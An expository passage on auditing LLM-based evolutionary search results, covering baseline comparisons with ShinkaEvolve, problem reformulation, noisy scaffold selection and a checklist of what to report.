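A result can be valid even if the search method contributed little to it. Gideoni and colleagues compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. One drew independent programs from a language model and kept the best. The other showed the model randomly chosen programs that had run successfully in the previous round, regardless of their scores. The first simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts could change if the experiment were repeated.

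How people set up the problem mattered more than the choice of search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimize. All three methods then reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's and came mainly from rewriting the problem.

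The starting program also affects what the search finds. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found its best result in all three runs that began with a minimal program. When it began with circles arranged in rings, two of three runs ended with a worse packing. With hints about good and bad solutions added to the prompt, all three runs that began with rings reached the best result. Gideoni and colleagues also reached that result by independently sampling 1,000 programs, after giving the model a function that finds the largest radii for a given set of centres. An audit should therefore record what the designer supplied at the start.

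Noisy scores can also create an apparent gain. In another experiment, the methods designed scaffolds (sequences of calls to a language model) to answer questions from a mathematics competition. They chose scaffolds using the 2024 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues tested those scaffolds on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every automated method, but by only about 5% for a handwritten scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The change of questions therefore probably explains only part of the automated methods' drop.

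Most of the rest was luck in the selection. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the chosen scaffolds again with ten repetitions per question, accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than first reported. Reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would have taken about 60 repetitions, too many to run for every candidate. Gideoni and colleagues instead screened scaffolds on a small sample and tested only the promising ones more thoroughly. This process selected a better scaffold, which performed about as well on the 2025 questions as a handwritten vote among ten answers.

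Evolutionary search sometimes beats simple baselines by a wide margin. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that, with equal token budgets, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the problem about points in a triangle, it won by 23% to 28%. With a different language model, its lead on the task of broadcasting data between cloud regions rose from about 5% or less to more than 50%. A designer can't predict the gap from someone else's results and has to run the baseline.

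The number of searches can also change how methods rank. On the same broadcasting task, Oved and colleagues found that the method that came last with a single search came first when they took the best of 40. Any "best score" should therefore be reported with the number of searches that produced it.

### What to report

The list below combines the COSEAL guidelines with the checks in this section. Anyone judging a result can use it to see what is missing.

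- **Objective.** Give the stated objective and the full scoring formula, with the value for each kind of failure. Say which limits belong to the task and which only kept the experiment affordable.
- **Search effort.** Report how many searches ran, how many candidates each one scored, and the cost in tokens and computing time. Include the searches that failed, and explain how you chose the winner.
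- **Set-up.** Publish the starting program and the prompt, including any hints. Describe every change to the evaluator or the formulation of the problem, and say whether you rescored older candidates afterwards.
- **Outcomes.** Count correct, wrong, timed-out, out-of-memory and crashed runs separately, along with evaluator failures. Eimer and colleagues recommend writing code that makes different types of error easy to tell apart, and logging time and memory even if nobody plans to use them. In one of their examples, a team that saved only the final scores had to spend another 2,000 processor hours when it needed the memory figures.
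- **Baselines.** Include a simple method with the same budget and the same tuning effort. Random search is often a suitable choice, and running it with two, four and ten times the resources shows how much extra computing the new method is worth.
- **Limit sweep.** Show the winner and the baseline under at least one shorter and one longer limit than the search used.
- **Held-out results.** Explain how you split the instances and how many finalists you tested on the held-out set. Give the result for each instance, the spread between seeds and the type of machine. If you use a statistical test, say whether you chose it in advance, and report the exact p-value.
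- **Independent check.** Say who wrote the second checker and what it compares. Report how many high-scoring candidates it rejected and why.
- **Parts.** List which components you removed and how each removal changed the score.
- **Files.** Release the winning program, the evaluator, the instances, the logs and the scripts that produced the figures. Eimer and colleagues warn that a partial release is not a substitute, because details such as software versions and data preparation can change the result. They suggest asking a co-author to repeat a small version of the experiment before the large one starts, which also shows whether the instructions are complete.
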